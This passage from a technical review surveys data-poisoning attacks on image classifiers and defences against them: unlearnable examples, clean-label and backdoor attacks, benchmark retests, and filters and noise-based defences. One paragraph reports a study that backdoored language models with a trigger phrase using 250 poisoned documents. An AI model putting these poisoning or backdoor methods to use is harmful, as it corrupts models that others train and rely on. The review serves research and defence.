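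### A little clean data restores accuracy

These attacks alter every training image, and their effect on overall accuracy mostly disappears if the victim has some clean images. Huang and colleagues measured 86.85% accuracy on CIFAR-10 when they added individual error-minimising noise to 80% of the training images, compared with 19.93% when they added it to all of them. *Efficient Availability Attacks against Supervised and Contrastive Learning Simultaneously*, a 2024 paper on faster attacks of this kind, reports that leaving 5% of the data clean raised accuracy to between 75.6% and 84.2%, depending on the attack.

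In Huang and colleagues' test, a network trained on only the clean 20% of the data reached 84.30% accuracy, and adding the 40,000 poisoned images raised that by less than three percentage points. The poisoning therefore largely succeeds for a data owner who wants to keep those images from being useful, but fails for an attacker who wants to disable the model. Autoregressive patterns can reduce accuracy below what the clean images alone would give. With 5% of the data clean, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues measured 62.69% accuracy when they trained on everything and 74.97% when they trained on only the clean images. *Beyond Full Poisoning* (2024) proposes a method for partly clean datasets and reports that it remains effective when clean data is added.

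Altering all the images of one class can make that class unlearnable even if the rest of the dataset is clean. When Yu and colleagues altered three of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, accuracy was 0.6% on those three and 94.0% on the others. Huang and colleagues protected 50 of the 10,575 people in a face dataset this way. The trained model recognised clean photographs of those 50 people only 16% of the time, compared with 86% for everyone else. Fowl and colleagues' adversarial examples reduced the recognition rate for protected people from 16% to 8%.

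The protection was weaker when the task was to decide whether two photographs show the same person. A model can learn general facial features from photographs of the thousands of unprotected people, and Huang and colleagues found that the model still performed well on the protected people.

### Adversarial training and compression

Adversarial training also undoes much of the damage. It teaches a network to give the same label to every image within a certain distance of each training image. The clean original is within ε of the poison, so if that distance is at least ε, the network learns the correct label for the original too. A network trained this way on Fowl and colleagues' poisons reached 83.01% accuracy. In Sandoval-Segura and colleagues' tests, a distance half the size of the perturbation was enough. Adversarially trained networks reached between about 80% and 83% accuracy for every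 attack, compared with 81.19% when trained on clean data.

Adversarial training requires more computation and lowers the victim's accuracy. Fowl and colleagues report that it lowers a ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet from 76.13% to 47.91% even with clean data. Attackers can also design their poisons to withstand it. *Robust Unlearnable Examples* (2022) minimises the loss of an adversarially trained network instead of an ordinary one, which adds a third level of optimisation and makes the attack less efficient. *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimisation* (2025) reported that adversarial training on its images reached only 74.5% accuracy, 21.5% below training on the originals. Some of that gap may come from adversarial training itself.

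Simple image processing has mixed results. Blurring images and mixing them together did little against Fowl and colleagues' adversarial examples, leaving accuracy below 16%. JPEG compression works better. *Reversible Unlearnable Examples* (2026) found that saving images at quality 75 raised accuracy by an average of 38% across four attacks, including error-minimising and error-maximising noise. Purpose-built defences work better still. In *Full spectrum Unlearnable Examples via Spectral Equalization* (2026), three of them largely neutralised most earlier methods, but not the paper's own new method, which spreads its changes across coarse and fine detail.

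### Retests with pretrained networks

Most of these results come from networks trained from random parameters, but someone who scrapes images would often start with a pretrained network. *When Priors Backfire* (Li, Xu et al., 2026) fine-tuned a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet, using altered CIFAR-10 images. Fine-tuning on clean images instead gave a test accuracy of 84.10%.

| Method | Trained from scratch | Pretrained |
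|---|---|---|
| Error-minimising noise | 16.42% | 61.82% |
| Robust error-minimising noise | 15.18% | 74.46% |
| Transferable unlearnable examples | 10.67% | 82.72% |
| Synthetic blocks | 13.54% | 54.20% |
| Game unlearnable examples | 13.25% | 23.17% |
| BAIT | 10.18% | 14.40% |

The from-scratch accuracies for error-minimising noise are identical to those in Huang and colleagues' paper, so they are probably not new measurements. Even so, most of the methods lose much of their strength in the last column. Game unlearnable examples left a pretrained ResNet-50 with an accuracy of 71.42%, although they look like an exception in that column.

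Li and colleagues explain that a pretrained network already has features for recognising image content, so the added pattern is no longer so much easier to learn. Consistent with this, the attack became stronger again as they replaced more of the pretrained layers with random ones. Using a pretrained surrogate to make error-minimising noise hardly helped, lowering the victim's accuracy only from 61.82% to 59.84%.

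BAIT, their own attack, again uses bilevel optimisation. It trains a surrogate for one step on altered images with correct labels. It then adds one class's pattern to images of another class and adjusts the pattern until the surrogate assigns those images to the pattern's class. The pattern must therefore influence the surrogate more than the image's content does, whereas noise that only makes images easier to classify need not. Making the patterns for CIFAR-10 takes 90 epochs of this procedure. This is much less computation than MetaPoison needs, but far more than the few seconds needed for synthetic blocks.

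BAIT also resisted JPEG compression. At quality 50, the pretrained network's accuracy was 17.12%, compared with 69.91% for error-minimising noise. Accuracy recovered only at quality 10, which visibly damages the images. It was then 68.08%, close to the 73.95% for clean images compressed the same way.

*SoK* (Zhang, Xia et al., 2026), a review of 187 papers on keeping data out of models, suggests that low test accuracy can understate what a network has learned. It reports that small changes to a trained network's parameters can recover knowledge that the perturbations seemed to have hidden. Once others have copied the images, the owner cannot alter those copies to counter such methods.

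## How the attacks fare under standard training

Most of the reported success rates for these attacks come from the papers that introduced them, and each paper used its own networks, training settings and limits on the poisons. Schwarzschild and colleagues rebuilt four attacks in close to their original settings, then changed one condition at a time and found that nearly every change made at least one attack much weaker. They also designed a benchmark that tests six attacks under the same rules.

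### Four attacks in their original settings

The four attacks were feature collision, Convex Polytope, the label-consistent backdoor of Turner, Tsipras and Mądry, and the hidden-trigger backdoor. Some of the original papers had tested only one pair of classes or a few fixed networks. Schwarzschild and colleagues ran 100 trials per setting. For each, they picked one of ten trained copies of the network, then drew the target, base class and base images at random.

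| Attack | Poisons | Bound | Victim | Attack success rate (± standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 50 | none | small AlexNet, all layers retrained | 92% (± 2.7) |
| Convex Polytope | 5 | 25.5/255 | ResNet-18, final layer trained on 500 images | 88% (± 3.3) |
| Label-consistent backdoor | 500 | 16/255 | narrow ResNet, trained from scratch | 86% (± 3.5) |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor | 800 | 16/255 | AlexNet variant, final layer trained on 50,000 images | 69% (± 4.6) |

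These figures are not a ranking of the attacks, because no two rows use the same set-up. The last figure is also uncertain, because two passages in the paper's appendix imply that the hidden-trigger baseline was 59%.

### One change at a time

Each row below changes one part of each attack's own baseline. A dash means the change did not apply or the baseline already included it.

| Change | Feature collision | Convex Polytope | Label-consistent backdoor | Hidden-trigger backdoor |
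|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 88% | 86% | 69% |
| Data augmentation and SGD | 51% | 12% | 1% | 11% |
| ResNet-18 as victim | 4% | – | 80% | 18% |
| Bound of 8/255 | 7% | 80% | 10% | 59% |
| Extractor pretrained on CIFAR-100 | 16% | 100% | 2% | 25% |
| Architecture unknown to attacker | 4% | 16% | – | 2% |
| Target flipped left to right | 7% | 40% | – | – |

#### Augmentation and the optimiser

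Feature collision and Convex Polytope had been tested only on networks pretrained with Adam, a variant of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each parameter. Image classifiers are more often trained with stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with momentum, along with random crops and flips. Schwarzschild and colleagues pretrained their networks this way and also normalised the colour values, which the baseline did not do.

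For Convex Polytope, the main text gives a success rate of 19.09% after this change, while the appendix gives 12%. A success rate over 100 trials must be a whole-number percentage, so the 19.09% is probably left over from an earlier run.

With augmentation, switching from Adam to SGD lowered Convex Polytope's success rate from 37% to 12%. Feature collision's rate went from 42% to 51%, a difference small enough to be chance, so most of its fall from 92% came from augmentation and normalisation. The paper concludes that networks trained with SGD are significantly harder to poison, but its results support this only for Convex Polytope.

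Augmentation also made the victims more accurate, raising a ResNet-18's test accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 87% to 95%. A more accurate network probably gives photographs of the same class more similar features, so a target frog has more real frogs close to it in feature space. Aghakhani and colleagues found that polytope attacks mostly fail for this reason.

The label-consistent backdoor failed because its trigger was a 3 × 3 pixel patch in the lower right corner, which random crops and flips move or cut off. Turner and colleagues' four-corner trigger avoids this, so the 1% result applies only to the single-corner version.

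*DP-InstaHide* (2021) reports a different ranking. It tested mixup, which blends pairs of training images and their labels, and CutMix, which pastes part of one image into another. Both stopped feature collision but were less effective against Convex Polytope. According to the paper, feature-collision poisons are easy to disturb because the attacker makes each one independently, while a group of poisons around the target tolerates more disturbance. The two results are compatible because mixup and CutMix alter the poisons themselves, whereas Schwarzschild and colleagues changed how the extractor had learned its features.

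#### The victim's network

Feature collision fell to 4% on a ResNet-18. The victim in this test retrains every layer, and a deeper network appears better able to learn features that again separate the poisons from the target. Geiping and colleagues found the same contrast between a six-layer network and a ResNet-18 when they trained victims from scratch.

That explanation cannot apply to the hidden-trigger backdoor, because its victim trains only the final layer. The attack works only if the trigger changes the features of many different photographs in a similar way. The 8 × 8 pixel patch covers a sixteenth of a CIFAR-10 image. It may affect a ResNet-18's features less than those of the AlexNet variant, though the paper does not test this.

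The label-consistent backdoor hardly changed. The difference between 86% and 80% is about the size of its standard error.

#### The perturbation bound

For feature collision, a bound of 8/255 rules out most of the 30% overlay that the attack needs when the victim retrains every layer.

The bound weakens the label-consistent backdoor in two ways. It applies to the finished poison, so each of the trigger's nine pixels can change by at most 8 levels. It also halves the adversarial change that makes the rest of the image harder to classify, so the victim model gains less from learning the trigger.

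Convex Polytope lost only 8 points, because small pixel changes can move an image far in the feature space of a known, frozen extractor. The hidden-trigger backdoor's drop may not be real, because the appendix describes 59% as no change from the baseline but elsewhere gives the baseline as 69%.

#### Pretraining on different data

In the original tests of three of the attacks, the victim model was pretrained on data that included the images later used to fine-tune it. Schwarzschild and colleagues replaced the feature extractors in these tests with ResNet-18s pretrained on CIFAR-100. Every attack except Convex Polytope did worse than in its baseline, so they conclude that proper transfer learning may be less vulnerable.

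However, the baselines for feature collision and the hidden-trigger backdoor used AlexNet victims, so this test changed the network as well as the data. Compared with the ResNet-18 row, which is a fairer baseline, pretraining on CIFAR-100 raised the success rate of feature collision from 4% to 16%, the hidden-trigger backdoor from 18% to 25%, and Convex Polytope from 88% to 100%. Each difference is small relative to its standard error, but all three suggest greater vulnerability. A plausible reason is that an extractor never trained to tell frogs from ships separates them less clearly.

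The label-consistent backdoor's success rate fell to 2% because the attack was designed for training from scratch. A frozen feature extractor cannot learn to detect the trigger, so the final layer has little to associate with the attacker's class.

#### Unknown architectures

The success rates of feature collision, Convex Polytope and the hidden-trigger backdoor all fell below 20% when the victim used an architecture that the attacker had not seen. Feature collision succeeded 4% of the time on an unfamiliar ResNet-18, but its success rate was the same on a ResNet-18 that the attacker knew, so the low rate is not evidence of poor transfer. The hidden-trigger backdoor's success rate fell from 69% to 18% when the victim was switched to a ResNet-18 that the attacker knew, and to 2% when the attacker did not know the architecture. The label-consistent backdoor's baseline already used different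 architectures for crafting and training.

#### Flipped targets and class pairs

An attacker who wants a particular car misclassified may not know which photograph the model will receive. As a rough test of this situation, Schwarzschild and colleagues mirrored each target image after crafting the poisons. Feature collision succeeded 7% of the time and Convex Polytope 40%. The poisons are fitted to the original image's point in feature space, and mirroring the image moves it to a different point.

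These victims had trained without random flips, so they had not been taught to give a photograph and its mirror image similar features. Flips might matter less against a victim trained with augmentation. Changes of lighting or viewpoint are harder for an attack to cover, although the version of Bullseye Polytope for several photographs partly covers them.

Early papers also chose convenient class pairs, but this does not seem to have inflated their results. Feature collision succeeded 80% of the time on its original pair (frog poisons, airplane targets) and 92% on random pairs. Convex Polytope succeeded 83% of the time on its original pair (ship poisons, frog targets) and 88% on random pairs, a difference that could easily be chance. For Bullseye Polytope, however, Aghakhani and colleagues found ships and frogs to be the easiest of all 90 pairs, so a pair's difficulty seems to depend on the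 attack and the networks. Testing on random pairs keeps the results from depending on the choice of a single pair.

#### The size of the trigger

Larger triggers worked better. The hidden-trigger backdoor succeeded 20% of the time with a patch of 3 × 3 pixels, 33% with 5 × 5 and 69% with 8 × 8. The pattern mattered too. When Schwarzschild and colleagues used the hidden-trigger patch, resized to 3 × 3, in the label-consistent backdoor, the latter's success rate fell from 86% to 2%.

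### The unified benchmark

The benchmark fixes everything that the earlier papers had varied:

- A seeded random procedure chooses 100 combinations of target and base images, the same for every attack.
- No colour value may change by more than 8/255, and backdoors may use any patch of 5 × 5 pixels.
- The attacker receives the parameters of one network. On CIFAR-10 this is a ResNet-18.
- Victims use SGD, normalisation, random crops and flips. The augmentation also applies to the poisons.

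In the transfer test, the victim freezes an extractor pretrained on CIFAR-100 and trains a final layer on 2,500 CIFAR-10 images, 25 of them poisons. The white-box score uses the attacker's own extractor. The black-box score is the average over two other architectures, VGG11 and MobileNetV2. In the from-scratch test, the victim trains for 200 epochs on all 50,000 images, including 500 poisons. The score is the average over all three architectures.

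The TinyImageNet tests follow the same plan with 250 poisons. The extractors are trained on the first 100 classes and the final layer on the other 100. The from-scratch test uses one architecture, VGG16, and only 25 trials.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 white-box | CIFAR-10 black-box | CIFAR-10 from scratch | TinyImageNet white-box | TinyImageNet black-box | TinyImageNet from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
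| Feature collision | 22% | 7% | 1.33% | 49% | 2% | 4% |
| Convex Polytope | 33% | 7% | 0.67% | 14% | 1% | 0% |
| Bullseye Polytope | 85% | 8.5% | 2.33% | 100% | 10.5% | 44% |
| Gradient matching | – | – | 26% | – | – | 32% |
| Label-consistent backdoor | 5% | 6.5% | 1% | 3% | 1% | 0% |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor | 10% | 9.5% | 2.67% | 3% | 0.5% | 0% |

Schwarzschild and colleagues did not run gradient matching (Witches' Brew) in the transfer tests because its own paper had not considered them.

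#### Reading the scores

Bullseye Polytope's success rate falls from 85% in the white-box test to 8.5% when the victim uses a different extractor, so its white-box strength depends on the attacker having the victim's exact extractor file. The danger is realistic because many victims use public extractors, but it is narrower than it appears from the white-box result alone.

The black-box scores look even weaker when compared with the error rates of clean networks. After clean training, the two black-box networks classify only about 80% and 75% of test images correctly. If their errors were spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, the networks would assign the attacker's label to 2% to 3% of targets without any poisoning.

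Feature collision's 22% success rate is far below the 100% that Shafahi and colleagues reported against a frozen extractor, where the final layer had more weights than training examples. Here a ResNet-18 produces 512 features for 2,500 examples, so the victim may misclassify the poisons instead of moving its decision boundary. The attacker is also limited by small images and a strict perturbation bound. Bullseye Polytope faces the same limits, but only the average of its poisons has to match the target.

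When victims trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, only gradient matching clearly worked. The other five attacks all scored below 3%, with a stated standard error of 5 points, so they cannot be ranked. When victims trained from scratch on TinyImageNet, Bullseye Polytope also did well, but its lead over gradient matching, 44% to 32%, is within the error for 25 trials. Poisons make up half of the base class there (250 images), compared with a tenth on CIFAR-10, which may help explain why an attack on the feature space succeeded.

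The benchmark scores may underestimate the backdoor attacks. The hidden-trigger attack originally used a patch with more than twice the area the benchmark allows, and the label-consistent attack worked best with 500 poisons in from-scratch training without augmentation.

#### Conflicting figures

Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues also publish a leaderboard, which matches the main table of their paper on CIFAR-10. The paper's appendix lists lower transfer scores for four attacks, including 16% instead of 22% for feature collision. On TinyImageNet, feature collision has a black-box score of 32% on the leaderboard but 2% in both of the paper's tables. The hidden-trigger average of 2.67% on CIFAR-10 is an arithmetic error, since the three scores behind it (0%, 4% and 1%) average 1.67%.

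For gradient matching, Geiping and colleagues report 29.67% on the same benchmark instead of 26%. The whole difference comes from one architecture:

| Version of gradient matching | ResNet-18 | MobileNetV2 | VGG11 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One surrogate, run by Schwarzschild and colleagues | 45% | 25% | 8% | 26% |
| One surrogate, run by Geiping and colleagues | 45% | 36% | 8% | 29.67% |
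| Four ResNet-18 surrogates | 55% | 37% | 7% | 33% |
| Two surrogates of each architecture | 49% | 38% | 35% | 40.67% |

In the last two rows, also from Geiping and colleagues, adding surrogates of the same architecture did not raise the attack's success rate against VGG11, but including VGG11 among the surrogates raised it from 8% to 35%. An attacker who can guess a few likely architectures is therefore much more dangerous than the 26% average implies.

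### Why a percentage is a poor measure of the budget

Papers usually give the poison budget as a percentage of the training data. Schwarzschild and colleagues held it at 1% and varied the size of the dataset, keeping the rest of each attack's baseline:

| Poisons | Training images | Feature collision | Convex Polytope | Label-consistent backdoor | Hidden-trigger backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
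| 5 | 500 | 46% | 100% | 6% | 26% |
| 50 | 5,000 | 63% | 88% | 10% | 50% |
| 200 | 20,000 | 76% | 76% | 4% | 56% |
| 400 | 40,000 | 80% | 43% | 68% | 62% |
| 500 | 50,000 | 78% | 26% | 92% | 53% |

Convex Polytope is the strongest of the four attacks with 500 training images and the weakest with 50,000. A final layer with 512 features can fit any labels on 500 images, including the poisons' labels. With 50,000 images, it is much less able to fit arbitrary labels, and there are a hundred times as many real examples near the target. The label-consistent backdoor needs enough poisons for the network to learn the trigger, and its success rate jumps between 200 and 400 poisons.

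Different baselines do not fully explain the results. Under the benchmark's common transfer rules, Convex Polytope's success rate rose from 19% with 5 poisons to 33% with 25, then fell to 4% with 500. Feature collision's success rate varied between 2% and 23% with no clear trend.

The ranking also depends on the number of poisons, even on the same dataset. In the benchmark's white-box test with 2,500 images, Convex Polytope had a higher success rate than feature collision with 25 poisons (33% vs. 22%), but a lower one with 250 (49% vs. 93%). When the attacker crafted feature-collision poisons on several architectures at once, the black-box success rate reached 69%. A budget of 250 is extreme, however, because it covers every training image in the base class.

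#### The share of a class

Most of these attacks alter images of only one class. In a dataset with K classes of equal size, poisoning a share p of the data means poisoning a share Kp of that class. A budget of 1% is a tenth of a class in CIFAR-10 and a whole class in CIFAR-100. A single-class attack on ImageNet could not use a budget of 1%, because each of the thousand classes is only about 0.1% of the data.

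Geiping and colleagues used a poison budget of 0.1% on ImageNet, a tenth of the usual 1% on CIFAR-10, but that is about 1,300 images, or nearly every photograph in the poison class. At 0.05%, where they reported 80% success, the attacker still controls about half of the class, far more than a single website would normally supply.

#### Numbers and targets

For some attacks, the absolute number of poisons matters more than their share. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters and planted a backdoor that made them produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The backdoor did not work with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 it worked at every model size, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.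 The 250 documents were 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest's.

These poisons contained obvious gibberish rather than subtle alterations, so the number does not carry over to images. Convex Polytope fell from 100% to 26% as the number of poisons grew, so a constant number of poisons is not a general rule either.

The choice of target can matter more than the number of poisons. Xu and colleagues ran gradient matching on the ten CIFAR-10 photographs that clean networks classified most reliably and on the ten they classified least reliably. Attacks on the least reliably classified photographs succeeded 70% of the time with 50 poisons, while attacks on the most reliably classified ones succeeded 64% of the time with 500 poisons and only 73% with 2,500, which is half of a class.

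A useful description of a budget therefore gives the number of poisons, the size of the dataset and the share of the affected class.

### Later retests

#### Targeted attacks

Xu and colleagues repeated the benchmark's white-box transfer test in 2025, separating easy targets from hard ones. Feature collision succeeded on 28.4% of the easy targets and 1.2% of the hard ones, while Bullseye Polytope succeeded on 94.7% and 49.8%. These results support the benchmark's averages of 22% for feature collision and 85% for Bullseye Polytope, which fall between the easy and hard figures. However, the 85% average doesn't show that Bullseye Polytope fails on about half of the hard targets.

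They also trained VGG-13 networks from scratch on CIFAR-10. For targets of medium difficulty, Bullseye Polytope succeeded at most 3% of the time, in line with the benchmark. Gradient matching succeeded in 78% to 97% of runs, compared with 8% on VGG11 in the benchmark. The attacker in the new test knew the victim's architecture, whereas the benchmark's attacker made the poisons using a ResNet-18.

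In October 2026, *SAGE* reported new results that follow the benchmark's protocol, with 20 trials per setting. Gradient matching now looked much stronger. The table compares tests of the attack on newly trained ResNet-18s with 500 CIFAR-10 poisons:

| Test | Bound | Victim's epochs | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schwarzschild and colleagues | 8/255 | 200 | 45% |
| He and colleagues | 8/255 | 160 | 35.4% |
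| *SAGE* | 8/255 | 200 | 75% |
| Geiping and colleagues | 16/255 | 40 | 90% |
| He and colleagues | 16/255 | 160 | 72.9% |
| *SAGE* | 16/255 | 200 | 95% |

With 20 trials, the standard error at 75% is about 10 points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap from 45%. The *SAGE* victims were ordinary networks with about 95% accuracy on clean images. Their results also suggest that long training does not reliably defeat the attack. The cause of the disagreement is unclear, and a success rate for gradient matching means little without the exact code and training settings.

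The transfer results in *SAGE* are harder to compare with the benchmark's. Feature collision succeeded 15% of the time at 8/255 and Bullseye Polytope 100%, which is close to the benchmark's ranking. But the attacker had 500 poisons instead of 25. The victims also reached about 95% accuracy, compared with 80% for the benchmark's ResNet-18, so the extractors or the training data must have differed.

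On TinyImageNet, retests have found success rates both below and above the benchmark's. *SAGE* measured 30% for Bullseye Polytope against VGG-16 networks trained from scratch, compared with 44% in the benchmark, though the small samples could explain the difference. Xu and colleagues used only about 50 poisons, a fifth of the benchmark's number, yet the attack succeeded in 34% to 75% of runs, depending on the targets and the label. They trained the victim networks for 40 epochs instead of 200 and attacked images of a single class.

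#### Backdoors

*SAGE* also tested four newer backdoor attacks using a fixed 100-epoch training recipe with random crops and flips. Each attack altered 500 CIFAR-10 images, a tenth of the target class. Narcissus, which optimises its trigger, succeeded 91.2% of the time. Three simple triggers, applied to images chosen by the Wicked Oddities method, had success rates of 89.7% to 93.8%. The benchmark's scores of 1% to 3% for training from scratch therefore no longer represent clean-label backdoors in general.

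The Narcissus result conflicts with that of Yang and colleagues, who measured 50.1% with the same number of poisons. Both teams say they used the attack's published settings. The simple triggers did well in both tests, so the argument that an attacker does not need an optimised trigger does not depend on which figure is right.

#### Newer training recipes and architectures

Many current training recipes add mixup, CutMix or cutout, which blanks out part of each image. *DP-InstaHide* measured gradient matching against victims trained with these augmentations. The success rate was 45% with mixup, 60% with cutout and 75% with CutMix. When the attacker trained the surrogate with the same augmentation, the rate rose to 73% with mixup and 81% with cutout but fell to 60% with CutMix. *Strong Data Augmentation Sanitizes Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks Without an Accuracy Tradeoff* (2020) reports nearly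 the same figures for mixup, averaged over 20 runs. At that sample size, the apparent drop for CutMix could be chance, but mixup clearly offers little protection against an attacker who expects it.

There is little evidence on newer architectures. *SAGE* and Xu and colleagues both used only ResNets and VGG networks, designs about a decade old. Yang and colleagues had mixed results with backdoors on transformers. Comparable tests of targeted poisons on transformers would show whether the benchmark's ranking still applies to the networks people now use.

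### What the benchmark does not measure

The benchmark scores attacks on success, regardless of how much computation they require. Xu and colleagues' timings imply that 100 sets of Convex Polytope poisons, at more than an hour per attack, would occupy one graphics card for over four days. Bullseye Polytope would need less than three hours and feature collision a little over one. To join the leaderboard, researchers must put their 100 poisoned datasets online so that others can check a score without crafting the poisons again, but they don't have to report how long the crafting took or how many surrogates it required.

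In the two training modes, victims either freeze the feature extractor or train from scratch. This also leaves out the common practice of starting from pretrained parameters and retraining every layer. Aghakhani and colleagues found Bullseye Polytope's largest advantage over Convex Polytope in that setting.

The limit on pixel changes is only a rough proxy for whether poisons would go unnoticed. Schwarzschild and colleagues chose it because most of the attacks aim to look natural to people, but they acknowledge that avoiding automated detection may matter more in practice. An attack can score well on the benchmark with poisons that a simple filter would remove.

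## Defences against cheap clean-label poisons

In a heuristic attack, the attacker pursues an intermediate goal, such as giving a poison the target's features. A defender can search the training data for signs of that goal, alter the images so that the poisons no longer achieve it, or limit how much any one example affects training. The survey *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) describes most training-time defences as largely ineffective against clean-label attacks. Some recent filters have done much better in their developers' tests, but few researchers have tested them against adaptive attacks, in which the attacker knows the defence and designs the poisons to evade it.

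### Wrong neighbours in feature space

Peri, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Deep k-NN Defense Against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks*, proposed a filter that victims apply before training:

1. Compute the feature representation of every training image.
2. For each image, find the k images with the closest features.
3. Discard the image if its label is not the most common one among those k neighbours.

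A dog photograph that collides with the target bird has a bird's features, so its neighbours are mostly real birds, and the only nearby images labelled "dog" are other poisons. If there are five poisons and k = 11, at most four of a poison's 11 neighbours can be other poisons, so the birds outnumber them. In general, poisons cannot form a majority if k is more than twice their number.

The victim does not know how many poisons there are, so Peri and colleagues recommend setting k to between one and two times the number of images in a class. With a smaller k, a poison's nearest neighbours may all be other poisons with the same label, so the filter keeps it. A larger k brings in images from neighbouring classes, so the filter discards more clean data. If the target's class is unusually small, it may have too few images to outvote the poisons. Copying its images until all classes were the same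 size made the filter almost perfectly effective again.

They tested the filter on poisons that had succeeded against undefended victims:

| Attack | Poisons removed | Clean images removed | Test accuracy after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision, 50 poisons per target | 799 of 800 | 0.6% | 74.6% |
| Convex Polytope, 5 poisons per target | 510 of 510 | 4.3% | 93.9% |

Every attack failed after filtering, and the victim models lost almost no accuracy. A simpler filter, which discards the images furthest from the centre of their class, removed 509 of the Convex Polytope poisons but only 395 of the feature-collision poisons.

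Peri and colleagues' filter requires no verified images, but they used feature extractors trained on clean data. They did not test it against an adaptive attack, and they warn that it may be less effective if poisons do not cluster near the target's class.

#### Why gradient matching escapes

Gradient matching does not require poisons to share the target's features. Geiping and colleagues measured how far their poisons' features were from the target and from the centre of the poisons' own class, and found that the poisons were distributed like clean images.

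They also tried an outlier filter on CIFAR-10, with 4% of the training set poisoned, or 2,000 images in a class of 5,000. When the filter discarded 500 images from that class, an average of 248 were poisons, compared with the 200 expected from random selection.

Filtering is also harder because these features came from a network trained on the poisons with their correct labels, which taught it to represent altered dog images as dogs. A victim who trains from scratch has no clean feature extractor for the task unless they obtain one elsewhere.

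*Friendly Noise against Adversarial Noise* (Liu, Yang and Mirzasoleiman, 2022) tested Deep k-NN against gradient matching. The attack succeeded 75% of the time with and without the filter. Filtering and training together took almost three hours, because the victim had to train one network to get features and another on the filtered data.

### Disturbing the poisons

Small perturbations have to be precise to work, so a victim can try to disrupt them without finding them first. Ordinary mixup and cutout reduce gradient matching's success rate, but much of the benefit disappears when the attacker trains the surrogate with the same augmentation. *Strong Data Augmentation Sanitizes Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks Without an Accuracy Tradeoff* also tested two stronger methods, mixup with four images instead of two and MaxUp, which makes several altered copies of each image and trains on the one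 with the highest loss.

| Victim's training | Attacker unaware of defence | Attacker aware of defence | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crops and flips only | 90% | 90% | 92.08% |
| Mixup with four images | 5% | 55% | 87.45% |
| MaxUp with cutout | 5% | 20% | 86.05% |

The paper's title therefore fits only the milder methods. The two stronger methods lowered accuracy by about five or six points. An attacker who anticipated four-way mixup still succeeded more than half the time. None of these methods needs trusted data, but MaxUp requires extra computation in training because the network must evaluate several copies of every image.

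The best augmentation depends on the attack. In one experiment that added a 4 × 4 patch to a tenth of one class, the backdoor's success rate was 57% with ordinary training, 42% with mixup and 23% with CutMix. CutMix can cut the patch apart, while mixup only makes it fainter.

#### Friendly Noise

Liu and colleagues add noise that is as large as possible without changing what the network predicts. They argue that effective poisons occupy small regions where the training loss is unusually high, so even slight changes to their pixels can alter their gradients. The victim first trains for five epochs, then looks for a perturbation e of each training image x that solves

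minimise over e: D(F(x + e), F(x)) − λ‖e‖, with ‖e‖∞ ≤ 16/255

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the predicted probabilities change. The other term rewards larger perturbations, and λ sets the balance between the two. The victim computes this "friendly" noise once per image and keeps it for the rest of training. In every later epoch, the victim also adds fresh random noise.

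Liu and colleagues tested the combination on CIFAR-10, here with random noise that raises or lowers each value by 16 levels:

| Attack | Victim's training | Success without defence | Success with defence | Accuracy without defence | Accuracy with defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient matching, 16/255 | from scratch | 75% | 0% | 93.50% | 91.52% |
| MetaPoison, 8/255 | from scratch | 45% | 20% | 87.61% | 90.82% |
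| Sleeper Agent (backdoor) | from scratch | 91.72% | 31.20% | 93.36% | 91.31% |
| Bullseye Polytope | final layer only | 100% | 35% | 92.13% | 79.35% |
| Feature collision | final layer only | 100% | 30% | 92.12% | 79.07% |

The defence lowers accuracy by about two points when the victim trains from scratch, but by 13 when the extractor is frozen, perhaps because a frozen extractor cannot adapt to noisy images. The MetaPoison comparison is confounded because only the defended victims trained with augmentation.

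The 0% success rate for gradient matching comes from 20 poisoned datasets. An attack that succeeds 10% of the time would fail on all 20 about one time in eight.

Uniform random noise of up to 32/255 is much simpler and worked about as well against gradient matching. With no friendly component, it also reduced attack success to 0% and left accuracy at 91.61%. Other kinds of random noise lowered accuracy by about four points when used alone, so the friendly component helped with those, but the experiment does not show that a victim needs it.

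The full defence took 37 minutes, including training, and used no trusted data. A form of adversarial training that simulates poisoning attacks also reduced attack success to 0%, with nearly the same accuracy, but took four and a half hours.

Liu and colleagues argue that adaptive attacks are impractical because there are far too many possible noise patterns, but attackers don't need to try them all. Gradient matching already handles random crops by sampling a few at each update. Liu and colleagues adapted Sleeper Agent in the same way, and its success rate against the defence was 31%, compared with 22% for the ordinary version. The standard errors are about 9 points, so the adaptation may have helped a little or not at all. They did not adapt gradient matching.

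### Limiting each example's influence

Differentially private training was designed to prevent a model from revealing whether a particular person's data were used to train it. In its usual form, each step shortens any example's gradient that exceeds a length C, then adds random noise to the total:

θ ← θ − (α/B)(Σᵢ gᵢ · min(1, C/‖gᵢ‖) + noise)

B is the number of examples in the batch and gᵢ is the gradient of example i. No example can move the parameters by more than αC/B in one step, and the noise hides small movements.

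The formal guarantee of differential privacy weakens quickly as the number of poisons grows. In its simplest version, it ensures that changing one example multiplies the probability of any outcome by at most e^κ, for some chosen κ. For 500 poisons the factor is e^(500κ). Unless κ is tiny, this bound rules out almost nothing, so any protection against hundreds of poisons has to be measured by experiment.

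Geiping and colleagues found that gradient noise strong enough to push gradient matching's success rate below 15% also lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by more than 20 points. To make the method scale, they limited the size of the whole batch's gradient instead of each example's, so their version lacks the formal guarantee. They kept that limit fixed and varied only the noise, which earlier research had identified as the important part.

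Other tests also found high costs:

| Test | Success without defence | Success with defence | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient matching, *Strong Data Augmentation* | 90% | 1% | 10.5 points |
| The same, attacker aware of defence | 90% | 40% | 10.5 points |
| Gradient matching, Liu and colleagues | 75% | 5% | 17.8 points |
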